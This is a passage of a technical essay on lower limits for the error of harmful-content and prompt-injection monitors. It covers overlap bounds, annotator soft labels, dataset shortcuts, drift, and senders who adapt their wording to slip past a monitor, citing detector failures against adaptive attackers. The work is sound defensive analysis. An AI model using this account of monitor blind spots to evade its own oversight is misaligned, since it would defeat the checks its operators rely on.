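Suppose a harmful-content monitor on a real platform has a balanced accuracy of 60.9%, the average of Xu's models at TV = 1. In Xu's test a perfect rule existed, so all 39.1 points of error were avoidable. If TV on the platform were 0.218, 60.9% would be the best balanced accuracy any monitor with those features could achieve.

Xu knows which case applies because Xu chose λ. A platform's operator doesn't choose P0 and P1, and can't learn them from results on invented data. The constructed tests make the first explanation hard to dismiss, since language models missed evidence that a 20-line program could find. The operator would have to measure overlap in the platform's own messages before blaming it for the classifier's misses.

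## Estimating the floor from labelled examples and human disagreement

A platform's operator usually has a sample of messages that people have labelled benign or harmful. Sampling error aside, any classifier's error rate on labelled examples it wasn't trained on gives an upper limit on the Bayes error. A lower limit is much harder to get, even if the distributions stay the same between labelling and use, because it has to hold for every classifier, including those nobody has built.

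*Lower bounds for Bayes error estimation* (Antos, Devroye and Györfi, 1999) proves that no estimator of the Bayes error has a guaranteed rate of convergence without assumptions about the distributions. For any estimator and any rate of convergence to zero, however slow, there is a distribution for which the estimator's average error matches or exceeds that rate at infinitely many sample sizes. Some estimators eventually reach the right answer, but without such assumptions nobody can say in advance how many examples they need.

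For example, suppose a platform's messages can have 10¹⁵ equally common feature values, and half of all messages are harmful. In one version, each value is always benign or always harmful, with no pattern across values, so P0 and P1 never overlap and both BC and the Bayes error are 0. In another version, a coin toss decides whether each message is harmful, so P0 and P1 are identical, BC is 1 and the Bayes error is 50%. An analyst who labels a million messages has only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of seeing any value twice. Without a repeat, the data in both versions is a list of different values with random-looking labels, so any estimate of the Bayes error is wrong by at least 25 percentage points in at least one version.

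A cautious procedure that reports only a lower limit has the same problem. To be right 95% of the time when the labels are fixed, it must report a floor of zero 95% of the time. It will then report zero almost as often when the true minimum is 50%.

Long messages rarely repeat word for word, so real samples have the same problem. To get a floor from them, we have to assume some connection between different messages, such as that similar messages are about equally likely to be harmful. If the feature has only a few values, like the word-list score, a modest sample is enough because every value appears many times. But the floor then applies only to monitors that use nothing beyond that feature.

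### Errors that lower the floor and errors that raise it

Underestimating BC only makes the floor lower than it could be, so it is safer than overestimating BC, which can put the floor above an error rate that a classifier could achieve.

Suppose the features are the 4,096 numbers in an embedding and the analyst has 1,000 examples of each class. P0 and P1 are the same Gaussian distribution, so the true BC is 1 and the floor at equal prevalence is 50%. The analyst doesn't know this, but does know that the features are independent with a variance of 1, and so has to estimate only the two means.

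Each estimated mean is slightly off. The difference between the two estimates has a variance of only 2/1,000 in any one feature, but the Gaussian formula sums the squared differences over all 4,096 features, giving about 8.19. One eighth of this is 1.02, so the estimated BC is exp(−1.02), or 0.36, and the estimated floor falls from 50% to 3.3%. The table shows how slowly the estimate improves with more data.

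| Examples per class | Squared distance due to noise alone | Estimated BC | Estimated floor (true value 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.19 | 0.359 | 3.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.819 | 0.903 | 28.5% |
| 100,000 | 0.0819 | 0.990 | 42.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00819 | 0.999 | 47.7% |

Repeating the exercise with new samples wouldn't expose the mistake, because nearly every sample of 1,000 per class gives a BC between 0.34 and 0.38. The 3.3% floor is still true here, but the matching upper bound, under which some monitor has an error of 18% or less, is false.

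In this simple case, the analyst can remove the bias by subtracting the expected noise of 8.19 from the squared distance. But the floor is so sensitive when BC is near 1 that an error of one standard deviation in the corrected distance still moves the floor from 50% to 39.5%. If the analyst also has to estimate the covariances, the formula fails, because a thousand examples vary in at most 999 directions and each estimated covariance matrix therefore has a determinant of zero.

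Estimating the BC by counting has the same bias as estimating it by fitting Gaussians. If a feature has 1,000 equally common values and the same distribution in both classes, and we draw 1,000 examples of each class, many values will appear in only one of the two samples by chance. The BC of the observed frequencies will then average about 0.60, although the true BC is 1. The bias comes from the square root in the definition of BC, which flattens out as its argument grows, so random errors in the frequencies lower its average.

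Merging values until each has plenty of examples can only raise BC, so it can push the estimated floor above the true Bayes error. In the earlier example, the benign and harmful scores follow Gaussians two standard deviations apart, and the Bayes error is 15.9%. If an analyst with unlimited data sorts these scores into two bins, divided at the harmful mean, half of the harmful messages and 2.3% of the benign ones land in the upper bin. The binned score has a BC of 0.806, which gives a "floor" of 20.4%. A monitor that reads the unbinned score and puts its threshold midway between the means has an error rate of 15.9%.

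Reducing each message to a classifier's score carries the same risk, because the score may omit most of the evidence. Xu's language models had an average balanced accuracy of 60.9% on leaks that a 20-line program caught every time. If a model with that accuracy had equal false-alarm and miss rates, the BC of its verdicts would give a floor of 39.1%, although the true floor was zero.

An analyst may well reduce an embedding to one score and then estimate that score's distributions from a limited sample. The reduction raises BC and the sampling noise lowers it, so the analyst can't call the result conservative without knowing which effect is larger.

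### Bounds from neighbouring examples

Some methods look at which examples lie close together instead of estimating the distributions. Berisha and colleagues estimate D, their alternative to BC, from a minimum spanning tree. They treat every example as a point in feature space and connect all the points, benign and harmful, with the set of links that has the smallest total length. Then they count the links that join a benign example to a harmful one. If there are C such links among N examples, D is approximately 1 − 2C/N.

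With 1,000 examples of each class and 400 mixed links, D is 0.6, which puts the Bayes error between 11.3% and 20%. If the two classes had the same distribution, about half the links would be mixed, D would be close to 0, and both limits would be close to 50%.

The method works because, in a dense enough sample, two linked examples have nearly the same features. If the probability of harm at that point is η, they belong to different classes with probability 2η(1 − η). Averaged over all messages, this is also the error rate that a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest known example, approaches as the data grow without limit. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart used that fact in 1967 to derive a lower limit on the Bayes error from the nearest-neighbour error R:

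e ≥ ½(1 − √(1 − 2R)).

Since C/N and R approach the same number, the tree and the nearest-neighbour classifier give the same two bounds. A later result covers classifiers that vote among the k closest examples. For two classes and k above 2, the Bayes error is at least the classifier's error divided by 1 + √(1/k). If nine neighbours give an error of 20%, the floor is 15%, compared with 11.3% when a single neighbour gives 20%.

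These inequalities hold for unlimited data. In a finite sample, the nearest example may be far away, and its label may be a poor guide to the message's own label. On the invented platform with 10¹⁵ values and fixed labels, a message's neighbours have unrelated labels, so about half the links are mixed and the estimated floor is close to 50%, although the true floor is zero. Neighbour methods therefore tend to produce a false floor, unlike the Gaussian calculation.

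*Convergence Rates for Empirical Estimation of Binary Classification Bounds* (Yasaei Sekeh, Noshad and colleagues, 2018) proves that the tree estimator's bias shrinks at least as fast as a certain power of the sample size, provided that the densities are bounded and don't change too abruptly. For the smoothest distributions the paper considers, with d features and N examples, the rate is N^(−1/(2d)). Halving this bound on the bias therefore takes 16 times as much data with two features, 256 times with four and about 65,000 times with eight. The estimator may do better than the bound, and embeddings may vary mainly in a few directions, but an estimate of the floor that relies on either possibility needs separate evidence for it.

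In *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations*, Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2025) measured the errors in estimates of the Bayes error. They created four pairs of distributions with a known Bayes error, from two plain Gaussian clusters to a bull's-eye in which one class surrounds part of the other, and ran 2,500 simulations of each scenario. They set a modest target of a 95% range less than five percentage points wide. Nearest-neighbour estimates were the most accurate overall, but they needed at least 1,000 examples per class to meet the target, and 2,500 with only four features. Other methods became more accurate than nearest neighbours as the number of features grew, but none of those met the target.

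### Testing estimators by adding noise

On real data nobody knows the right answer, so an estimator's mistakes are hard to see. Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Bayes Error Estimators on Real-World Datasets with FeeBee*, found a way to test estimators anyway. They replace a share ρ of the labels with random ones. If the Bayes error was e before, with two classes it becomes exactly

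e + ρ(½ − e).

The value of e is still unknown but lies between zero and the error s of the best known model, so the new Bayes error lies between ρ/2 and s + ρ(½ − s). If the best model has an error of 4% and half the labels are randomised, the new Bayes error is between 25% and 27%. FeeBee repeats this at many noise levels and penalises an estimator by how far its estimates fall outside the range. An estimator that always returns zero is within the range on the original data but falls below it once noise is added.

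Renggli and colleagues tested seven estimators on three image datasets and three sets of text reviews. Every method needed the raw data converted into suitable features first, usually with a pretrained model. Nearest-neighbour methods gave the best lower bounds, and the spanning-tree method also did well. Methods that first estimated the densities did worse. No estimator was best at both lower and upper bounds.

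For the nearest-neighbour and tree methods, most of the penalty on the lower bounds came from estimates that were too high, which is more worrying than how the methods ranked. One of the datasets was an ordinary two-class text problem, with 50,000 IMDB film reviews to sort into positive and negative. The best model had an error of 3.8% on it. Averaged over the noise levels, the single-neighbour "lower bound" was about six percentage points above the highest value that this error allowed. Renggli and colleagues expect better features to reduce the excess. They also tried multiplying a simple classifier's error by a constant such as 0.8, a shortcut that no theorem supports, and got worse lower bounds than with a single neighbour.

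FeeBee can show that an estimated floor is too high, but not that it is correct. Two estimators that put the Bayes error of the film-review task at 0% and 3.8% would both get a perfect score if they adjusted correctly for the added noise. The test is even weaker when the best model's error is high. On Yelp reviews, where that error was 27.8%, one nearest-neighbour method scored a perfect 0.00 even though its estimates visibly failed to follow the rising error.

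Random relabelling may also differ from the ambiguity in real data. Wheat and colleagues point out that it scatters wrong labels everywhere, whereas measurement errors mix the classes mainly along their boundaries. An estimator could do well in one case and badly in the other, even if the Bayes error is the same in both.

### Averaging the uncertainty

Suppose each example came with a soft label η, the probability that a message with those features is harmful, instead of a label of harmful or benign. The best rule calls the message harmful if η is above ½ and benign otherwise, so it is wrong with probability min(η, 1 − η). The Bayes error is the average of this probability over all messages.

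In the word-list example at equal prevalence, "low", "middle" and "high" make up 40%, 20% and 40% of messages, and their soft labels are 0.125, 0.5 and 0.875. The average of the smaller of each label and one minus that label is 0.4 × 0.125 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.125, or 20%, as before.

Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) turned this identity into an estimator in *Is the performance of my deep network too good to be true?* With n correct soft labels from randomly chosen messages, the estimate is within √(ln(40)/(8n)) of the Bayes error at least 95% of the time. This margin is 2.1 percentage points for 1,000 messages and 0.7 for 10,000, and it doesn't depend on the number of features. The analyst needs only the soft labels, so a platform could release them without releasing anybody's posts.

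This doesn't contradict the no-rate theorem. On the invented platform, the soft labels would all be 0 or 1 in one version and all ½ in the other, so a single soft label would show which version it was. The hard part is now obtaining the soft labels rather than estimating the error.

Correct soft labels would also make the Bhattacharyya bound unnecessary. BC is the average of √(η(1 − η)) divided by √(π0π1), so the same list of labels that gives BC also gives the exact Bayes error. It also gives the lowest miss rate at any false-alarm rate. To find it, one sorts the messages by η, flags from the top until the false-alarm allowance runs out, and adds up the η of the remaining messages. For the word list at α = 10%, this flags the "high" messages and misses 30% of the harm, which is the true minimum.

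Ishida and colleagues also derive a version for people who hold only harmful examples. It needs the prevalence and, for each harmful example, the probability r that a message with its features is harmful:

e = π1·(1 − average of max(0, 2 − 1/r)).

The usual substitute for η is the share of annotators who choose "harmful". With few annotators, this makes the estimated Bayes error too low. If η is ½ and three people vote independently, they split two to one with probability ¾, so the smaller share averages 25% instead of 50%. With 50 annotators it averages about 44%, and with one it is always zero. As long as the votes are independent draws from the right probability, the estimate is on average no higher than the true Bayes error, so it can still serve as a floor.

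*Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that this shortfall is small for clear-cut messages. For a given message labelled by m annotators, it is at most η(1 − η)/(m·|2η − 1|). With ten annotators and η = 0.9, that is about 1.1 percentage points. Near η = ½, the shortfall shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√m.

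### An estimate that a real model had already beaten

Ishida and colleagues suggested that the best image classifiers had reached, or were about to reach, the Bayes error on some benchmarks. Ushio and colleagues found a problem with that conclusion when they used the CIFAR-10 photographs for the simpler task of telling animals from everything else. About 50 people had labelled each image, and averaging the share who chose the less popular label gave an estimated Bayes error higher than the 0.05% error of a Vision Transformer. A model can't beat the Bayes error except by luck, so the estimate was too high.

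The annotators answered a harder question than the one the benchmark scores, because they saw images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, while the original labels came, in effect, from the full-size pictures. People may be unsure whether a blurry shape is a bird or an aeroplane even though the recorded label is quite reliable. Moderation data could have the same fault if annotators see only the comment while the official label comes from a reviewer who read the whole thread.

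Ushio and colleagues correct such soft labels with isotonic calibration, which uses one ordinary label per item. It keeps the order of the soft labels but replaces their values with the non-decreasing sequence that best fits the ordinary labels. Suppose five messages have soft labels 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, and their recorded labels are benign, benign, harmful, benign and harmful. The best-fitting sequence is 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, which lowers the estimated Bayes error from 32% to 20%. On CIFAR-10, calibration brought the estimates down to far more reasonable values.

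The estimate depends on the calibration method. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, sorting the soft labels into 25 groups and using each group's average produced an estimate well above the error of a model that Ushio and colleagues had trained. In their FeeBee tests on the same images, estimates from isotonic calibration fell outside the permitted range by an average of 0.24 percentage points, and those from beta calibration by 8.8.

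Soft labels can be calibrated and still give a poor estimate of the Bayes error. Suppose the classes never overlap, half of the messages are harmful, and every message gets a soft label of 0.5. These labels are perfectly calibrated, because half of the messages labelled 0.5 are harmful. But the estimated Bayes error is 50%, while the true Bayes error is 0.

Ushio and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the distorted soft labels rank the messages in the same order as the true probabilities. The estimate then approaches the Bayes error as the amount of data grows. In simulations, the estimates stayed close to the truth as long as fewer than about 2.5% of pairs were in the wrong order.

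The estimated floor for moderation depends mostly on the assumption that the score ranks messages exactly by their probability of harm. Such a score loses no relevant information, for the same reason that the ratio P1/P0 has the same BC as the whole message. If an analyst instead calibrates an ordinary classifier's score, the estimate approaches the lowest error possible using only that score, and the full message may allow a lower error. The analyst would then be mistaking the best that classifier could do with better thresholds for a limit on all monitors.

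Ushio and colleagues' own peer-review example has this weakness. They estimated how often an ideal reviewer would err on 32,829 submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, using each paper's average reviewer score as its soft label and the final decision as its ordinary label. Unless the average score ranks papers exactly by their chance of acceptance, the estimate reflects the scores more than the papers themselves.

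### Balanced error and AUROC when harm is rare

The overall error says little when harm is rare, so the newer work in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* matters more for moderation. There Ushio and colleagues show that the lowest possible balanced error is the average of

½·min(η/π1, (1 − η)/π0).

The rule that reaches it flags a message when η is at least π1, the prevalence, instead of ½. They also give the highest possible AUROC, which is

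1 − (average of min(η(1 − η′), η′(1 − η))) / (2π0π1),

where η and η′ are the soft labels of two messages picked at random. For the word list, this comes to 86%.

If the prevalence is known, the estimate of the best balanced error is as precise as the estimate of the Bayes error, within 0.7 percentage points for 10,000 correct soft labels. For AUROC, when 1% of messages are harmful, the same number of labels guarantees only that the estimate is within about 19 points. If the analyst also has to estimate the prevalence, the guarantee for the balanced error widens to 63 points, which is useless because that error can't exceed 50%. Narrowing the guarantee to five points would take about 1.6 million soft labels. These are worst cases, and typical errors may be much smaller, but a proof of the floor has to use the guarantee.

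Distorted soft labels weaken the guarantee, because the bound on the estimation error then shrinks only with the cube root of the sample size and grows in proportion to 1/π1 when harm is rare.

In simulations with 10,000 messages, a prevalence of 20% and a true optimum of 7.9%, estimates from correct or recalibrated soft labels were close to the truth. The errors of estimates from uncorrected labels were an order of magnitude larger than the width of the confidence intervals. Ushio and colleagues then applied their estimators to images, ICLR reviews, and pairs of sentences in which annotators judge whether one follows from the other. They compared two algebraically equivalent versions of each formula to see which was less variable. The results don't show how low the error could go on any of these tasks, and none of the datasets concerns harmful content.

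The same paper extends FeeBee to both measures and checks whether the new scores detect bias. Shifting the balanced-error estimates by 15 percentage points, without making them more variable, raised the score from 0 to 0.03. The ordinary standard error didn't change, so a narrow confidence interval doesn't rule out a biased floor. The new scores can also miss a bias that shrinks as more noise is added.

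### What annotators disagree about

Toxic comments seem ideal for soft labels, because several people often label the same comment and they frequently disagree. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (2021), Gordon, Zhou and colleagues estimated how consistently each annotator would answer if asked again and used this to separate stable opinions from noise. They then compared a classifier's output with each annotator's stable opinion instead of a single combined label. This lowered the AUROC on a comment-toxicity task from 0.95 to 0.73.

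That drop shows how much the answer depends on whose judgement counts as correct, but it isn't a floor, because a better classifier might have done better. If 30% of people sincerely consider a comment toxic and 70% don't, any single verdict contradicts at least 30% of them. If η is the share of people who call a comment toxic, the average of min(η, 1 − η) over all comments is a lower limit on how often a monitor contradicts a randomly chosen person. This limit applies only to monitors that give everyone the same verdict, so one that adapted its verdict to each reader's standards could go lower.

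Platforms usually enforce one policy, and a panel or designated reviewer assigns the label, so the floor depends on how the platform settles disagreements. The table shows the lowest possible error on comments that 30% of annotators would call harmful, when the official label is the majority vote of a randomly chosen panel.

| Who decides the official label | Lowest possible error on these comments |
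|---|---|
| One annotator | 30% |
| Three annotators | 21.6% |
| Five annotators | 16.3% |
| Twenty-five annotators | about 2% |
| Everyone | 0% |

The comments and the people are the same in every row. If the platform uses five-person panels, plugging the 30% share into the formula overstates the floor, and nearly half of the resulting estimate is excess. The soft label has to be the probability of the official label, which isn't generally the share of individual votes.

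Careless labelling can distort these estimates even more when harm is rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 messages are harmful and that every message is perfectly clear, but annotators click the wrong button 2% of the time. They will label about 198 benign messages and 98 harmful ones as harmful. A perfect monitor, which flags only the 100 harmful messages, will appear to miss 67% of the harm when scored against these labels. If the analyst instead collects many votes per message, 2% of the votes on each benign message will be "harmful", and the soft-label formula will give a best possible balanced error of about 33%, when the true value is zero.

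A majority vote among five annotators nearly eliminates this problem. If they make mistakes independently, fewer than one of the 9,900 benign messages gets the wrong label on average, and the perfect monitor's apparent miss rate falls below 1%. Voting doesn't help if the annotators share a misunderstanding, such as taking a reclaimed slur for an insult, because they will then agree on the wrong label.

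Ambiguity, differing values and carelessness can all produce the same 30% share of votes, so telling them apart requires further questions to the annotators. Asking the same people again after a few weeks shows how much of the disagreement is noise, although someone who is torn about a borderline comment may also change their mind. If people give the same answers twice and still disagree with one another, they are probably applying different standards, and a clearer policy might reduce the disagreement. Showing them the rest of the conversation tests for ambiguity. If the extra context resolves the disagreement, the cause was missing features, and the disagreement sets a floor only for monitors that can't see that context either.

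Annotators can also agree on a wrong soft label. If the label describes the sender's intent and one in 1,000 people who ask a question means harm, the correct soft label is 0.001. But every annotator who reads the question may call it benign, which gives a soft label of 0. Adding annotators wouldn't correct this, because none of them knows anything about the senders. The operator would have to find out what the senders went on to do.

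## Learned features, new data and adversaries

Even with perfect labels, an analyst has to choose the features in which to measure the overlap. Most modern monitors use features that a neural network has learned to compute, such as an embedding or the activations in one layer. BC then depends partly on the network and the examples, so it can change when somebody retrains the network, reads a different layer or collects messages from another source, even if the definition of harm stays the same.

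### Features that training has pulled apart

Training adjusts a classifier's features until the harmful and benign training examples lie far apart. Some of that separation reflects real differences, and some reflects accidents of the sample. In the earlier case of two identical distributions over 4,096 features, with 1,000 examples of each class, a flat boundary can almost always divide the 2,000 points, whatever their labels, because there are fewer points than dimensions. Some weighted sum of the features therefore gives every harmful training example a higher score than every benign one. That score has a BC of 0 on the training examples but a BC of 1 on new messages.

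A BC measured on training data is therefore too low, and so is the floor computed from it. The analyst can avoid this by measuring BC on examples that were not used to train the model or to choose between layers or models. Picking the layer that happens to separate those examples best would bring some of the bias back.

A floor computed from a network's features still depends on the network, even when it is estimated on fresh examples. Turning text into features can't reduce the overlap between the two classes but can increase it, so the floor may still be too high for a monitor that reads the text.

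The choice of layer can greatly affect the bound. The detector in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* groups known safe examples by their activations and scores a new input by its distance from the nearest group. In Llama 3 8B, its AUROC against a collection of attacks was 0.799 at layer 24 and 0.956 at layer 25. If the scores in both layers were Gaussian with equal variances, the BC would be 0.84 at layer 24 and 0.48 at layer 25. At equal prevalence, the lower bound on the overall error would then be 22.8% at layer 24 and 6.2% at layer 25.

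The text is the same in both cases, and Nikolaou and colleagues proved that the exact activations in either layer almost surely identify it. The jump must therefore come from what the detector extracts. Part of it may come from the detector's settings, which stayed at the values used for layer 25. No depth is generally best. In Gemma 4 26B, the AUROC was 0.963 at layer 12 and 0.807 at layer 20.

Results also differ between models. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained simple classifiers on the activations of several language models and tested them on attacks from a dataset left out of training. On one such dataset, the classifier caught 98.9% of the attacks using Llama-3.1-8B's activations and none using Qwen-3.5-2B's. These are detection rates at one threshold, so the zero may reflect a bad threshold more than overlap between the classes.

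*Local Sparsity* divides the gap between a detector's error and the Bayes error into three nonnegative parts. The first comes from fitting the final decision rule imperfectly, the second from restricting that rule to a simple form, and the third from the information lost when the detector reduces its features to a group number and a distance. The Bayes error is that of the network's features, so it includes any overlap between classes the network added when it turned text into features.

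The paper also gives an upper limit on the information loss. This limit is the lowest error of any rule that reads only the group number, which is ½(1 − TV) at equal prevalence. Because there are few groups, an analyst can estimate it without assumptions about smoothness. With 50 groups and 10,000 new examples of each class, the estimate is within 4.9 percentage points of the true value at least 95% of the time. But this error is also an upper limit on the Bayes error, so it can't serve as a floor.

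### Separation that has nothing to do with harm

Researchers usually build a test set by combining public datasets, which differ in much more than harmfulness. Fomin combined 18 datasets containing 105,000 prompts in total. The prompts included ordinary emails and questions, harmful requests, jailbreaks, and prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a document or web page that a model reads.

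A classifier trained on Llama-3.1-8B's activations had an AUROC of 0.996 with the usual random split, where every dataset supplies both training and test examples. When Fomin instead held out one whole dataset at a time, trained on the others and pooled the results, the AUROC fell to 0.912. Across four models, the drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 percentage points.

A separate classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy when it used the output of a sparse autoencoder, compared with 89.1% for the raw activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites activations as a long list of numbers, most of them zero. Eleven of the datasets contain only malicious or only benign prompts, so identifying one of them as the source also reveals the prompt's label.

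Suppose every benign example is an email with a signature and no harmful example has one. BC is then 0, even if the messages are otherwise indistinguishable. On a platform where nobody signs their messages, BC could be close to 1. A floor measured on the combined data would be far too low for the platform.

The drop in AUROC doesn't measure how much of the separation was of this kind. Accuracy also fell on datasets with both classes. On one that was half malicious, it was 94.5% when the training data included examples from the same source and 69.1% when it didn't. A held-out dataset may also contain unfamiliar attacks. Pooling ranks scores from different classifiers together, which could lower the AUROC even if each classifier ranked its own test set well.

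Fomin doesn't claim that dataset shortcuts cause the gap. Deleting 14 suspect features changed the pooled AUROC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Deleting the 16 activation directions that best predicted the source lowered accuracy on held-out datasets by 1.75 points, while deleting random directions made almost no difference. Some directions therefore seem to carry information about both source and harm, which makes it hard to remove one and keep the other.

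A high AUROC on data from few sources needs the same caution. In *Reflex-Guard*, Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) classified prompts from 384-dimensional embeddings and reached an AUROC of 0.990. All their benign prompts, in training and testing, came from a single English-language collection. The harmful ones came from other collections, and 800 of the 2,568 harmful test prompts were in Bengali, so a classifier could have recognised many of them by language alone. The result shows that these collections overlap little in the embedding, but it is weak evidence about a platform where harmful and benign users write in the same language.

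### A different mix of benign users

P0 changes whenever the benign users change. The jailbreak detector in *What Intermediate Layers Know* uses a middle layer to measure a model's uncertainty about the next word at each position in the prompt. One of its scores is the share of steps at which this uncertainty moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts for that model. The table gives the score's average AUROC against three sets of harmful prompts.

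| Model | Ordinary benign prompts | Benign prompts on sensitive subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.941 | 0.348 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.941 | 0.347 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.759 | 0.436 |

Against one of the harmful sets, Llama's score had an AUROC of 0.090. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the ranking has reversed, and flipping the score would give 0.910, which is good separation. The paper attributes the drop to overlap, but the Bhattacharyya coefficient (BC) doesn't depend on which class has the higher scores, so it may be quite low in that comparison.

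A monitor's operator could use the reversed score only if they knew that all benign users asked about sensitive subjects. If half the benign prompts were ordinary and half were sensitive, the AUROC would be the average of the AUROCs for the two groups, or about 0.64 for Llama. Mixing two benign populations can therefore make a score much less useful, even when it separates each from the harmful prompts.

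The tests of that detector measured only ranking by a single score, and richer features may cope better. When *Local Sparsity* added two unfamiliar collections of benign text to its test, the AUROC of one detector fell to between 0.265 and 0.750 across six models. Rescaling the distances separately within each group, using 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new benign data, raised the AUROC to at least 0.962. So most of the loss came from comparing distances in different groups on one scale, not from overlap between unsafe and benign texts when group number and distance are considered together. But the unsafe and new benign texts came from different datasets and fell into different groups, so the rescaling may partly have separated the texts by source.

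How much a new mix of users can change a floor depends on whether benign users arrive or leave. Suppose newcomers write 20% of benign messages and the other 80% are distributed as before. A monitor that flags 1% of all benign messages can flag at most 1.25% of those from existing users, so the old floor for α = 1.25% still holds. For the Gaussians with a BC of 0.607, this lowers the floor on the miss rate from 27.5% to 26.4%. The old figure is therefore too high by at most 1.1 percentage points, but it may be far below the true minimum if the newcomers resemble harmful users.

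Departures can cause larger errors in a claimed floor. The toxicologists and novelists in the earlier example are the 5% of benign accounts that look exactly like harmful ones, and they force a miss rate of at least 80% at α = 1%. If many of them move to a separate service for verified professionals and their share falls to 1%, a monitor can flag all the remaining look-alikes within its allowance and catch every harmful account. The minimum miss rate is then zero, so 80% is no longer a floor. If their share instead rose to 10%, the minimum would be 90% and the old figure would be too low.

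When we know only that a distribution has drifted a little, we can treat arccos BC as the angle between two distributions, because √P0 and √P1 are vectors of length 1 and BC is the cosine of the angle between them. If the new P0 has a BC of 0.99 with the old one, it has moved by 8.1 degrees, and its angle with P1 can change by no more than that. For Gaussians with equal variances, this is a shift of only 0.28 standard deviations. Yet a BC of 0.607 between P0 and P1 could become anything from 0.488 to 0.713, which would put the floor on the miss rate at α = 1% between 15.9% and 40.8%. The highest floor guaranteed to hold for any drift of this size is therefore 15.9%.

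### New kinds of harm

When a new kind of harm appears alongside the old ones, the floor on the miss rate for the old kinds still implies a weaker floor for all harmful messages. Suppose the new kind makes up 20% of harmful messages, and every monitor with the permitted 1% false-alarm rate misses at least 27.5% of the old kinds. Then every such monitor misses at least 0.8 × 27.5%, or 22%, of all harmful messages. If the new kind is easy to recognise, the old figure of 27.5% may be too high for the new mix. If the new kind looks exactly like benign content, the monitor misses 99% of it, so the floor rises to 22% + 0.2 × 99%, or 41.8%, and the old figure is too low. If new kinds replace the old ones entirely, the old figure no longer applies, and a new floor can't be estimated until somebody collects examples.

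The miss rates of existing detectors vary a lot between kinds of attack. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set the threshold of each of three published prompt-injection detectors to give a false-alarm rate of 1% on a standard benchmark, then tested the detectors on other collections with the same thresholds. The miss rate ranged from 1% to 97%, depending on the detector and the kind of attack.

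On average, the detectors gave the missed attacks a probability of at most about 1% of being attacks. A score of 1% can still be informative if benign messages score 0.1%. Overlap depends on how the two groups' scores compare, so low scores alone don't show that the detectors couldn't distinguish these attacks from benign text.

Ahmed and colleagues describe a possible case. Their classifier missed all 60 prompts of one harmful family at its default threshold of 0.25. They report that a threshold of 0.03 caught all 60 without flagging any of 2,000 benign prompts. If that is right, every miss was due to the threshold rather than to overlap. But their other figures seem to conflict with this. They put most of the family's scores between 0.019 and 0.023, which is also below 0.03. They also give 0.027 as the highest benign score, although about 5% of the classifier's flags at 0.25 were false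 alarms.

Collecting more test data helps only if it contains the new kind of harm. If that kind makes up one in 10,000 test examples, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none, and no analysis of that sample can show how well a monitor would handle that harm. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) uses this argument to prove a lower limit on the error of any estimate of a model's risk, for models that behave unsafely only on inputs that are rare in testing and common in use. The theorem concerns tests of AI models, not content classifiers, but the same sampling problem affects both.

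### People who respond to the monitor

So far, P1 has changed for reasons unrelated to the monitor. Some people who send harmful messages notice what gets blocked and choose wording closer to benign use, so P1 depends on the rule the operator chooses.

In the word-list example, a monitor that flags "high" messages has a false-alarm rate of 10% and a miss rate of 30%. Suppose senders can lower a message's score by one level without defeating its purpose. Once they know the rule, they move every "high" message to "middle", and the monitor misses every harmful message.

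BC falls from 0.729 to 0.689, because no harmful message now has a "high" score while 10% of benign ones still do. The floor on the miss rate at α = 10% also falls, from 22.6% to 18.0%. But the lowest possible miss rate at that α rises from 30% to 55%, which the operator can reach by flagging half of the "middle" messages at random. Senders would then have a reason to leave their messages at "high", since this rule doesn't flag them. P1 changes each time senders respond to a new rule, so no single BC describes the situation.

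To state a floor in this case, we have to fix the set of distributions that senders can produce before anybody chooses a monitor. Let BC* be the highest BC between P0 and any distribution in this set. Then for every monitor with false-alarm rate α, some permitted P1 gives a miss rate of at least

sin²(arcsin BC* − arcsin √α).

The proof is to apply the earlier floor to the P1 that has the highest BC, since that P1 doesn't depend on the monitor.

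In the example, 10% of harmful messages start at "low" and 20% start at "middle", so at most 30% can end up at "low". The overlap is greatest, with a BC of 0.917, when 30% of harmful messages end up at "low", 46.7% at "middle" and 23.3% at "high". The worst-case floor at α = 10% is therefore 55.2%.

The exact worst-case miss rate is 76.7%. An operator can guarantee a rate no higher than this by flagging a third of "middle" messages and a third of "high" ones at random. At least 70% of harmful messages must stay in those two levels, so the rule catches at least 23.3% of all harmful messages whatever the senders do. No monitor with the same false-alarm rate does better against the distribution with the greatest overlap.

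The old floor of 22.6% is too low for the worst case. The new floor of 55.2% doesn't apply to every sender, though. People who don't try to adapt could still have a miss rate of 30% under a rule that flags "high", so a platform wouldn't necessarily observe 55.2%.

*Local Sparsity* reports a detector that ranked fixed test inputs well but flagged none of the inputs from an adaptive attacker in 100 trials on two models. But one detector's failure doesn't establish a lower limit on the miss rates other detectors could achieve.

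### What allowed changes do to the Bayes error

Research on image classifiers has combined the Bayes error with a permitted set. A classifier is robust at an image if it classifies the image correctly under every allowed small change to the pixels, including no change. In *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, Zhang and Sun (2024) asked whether overlap between the classes limits how often any classifier can be robust. They spread each class's distribution evenly over the allowed changes and proved that this never lowers the Bayes error. BC can't fall either, because adding a random change to every input is a form of random processing.

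For example, suppose a feature is a single number, spread evenly from 0 to 1 for benign content and from 1 to 2 for harmful content. A cut-off at 1 then makes no errors. If every value moves by a random amount of up to 0.25 in either direction, BC rises from 0 to 0.196 and the Bayes error at equal prevalence rises from 0 to 6.25%.

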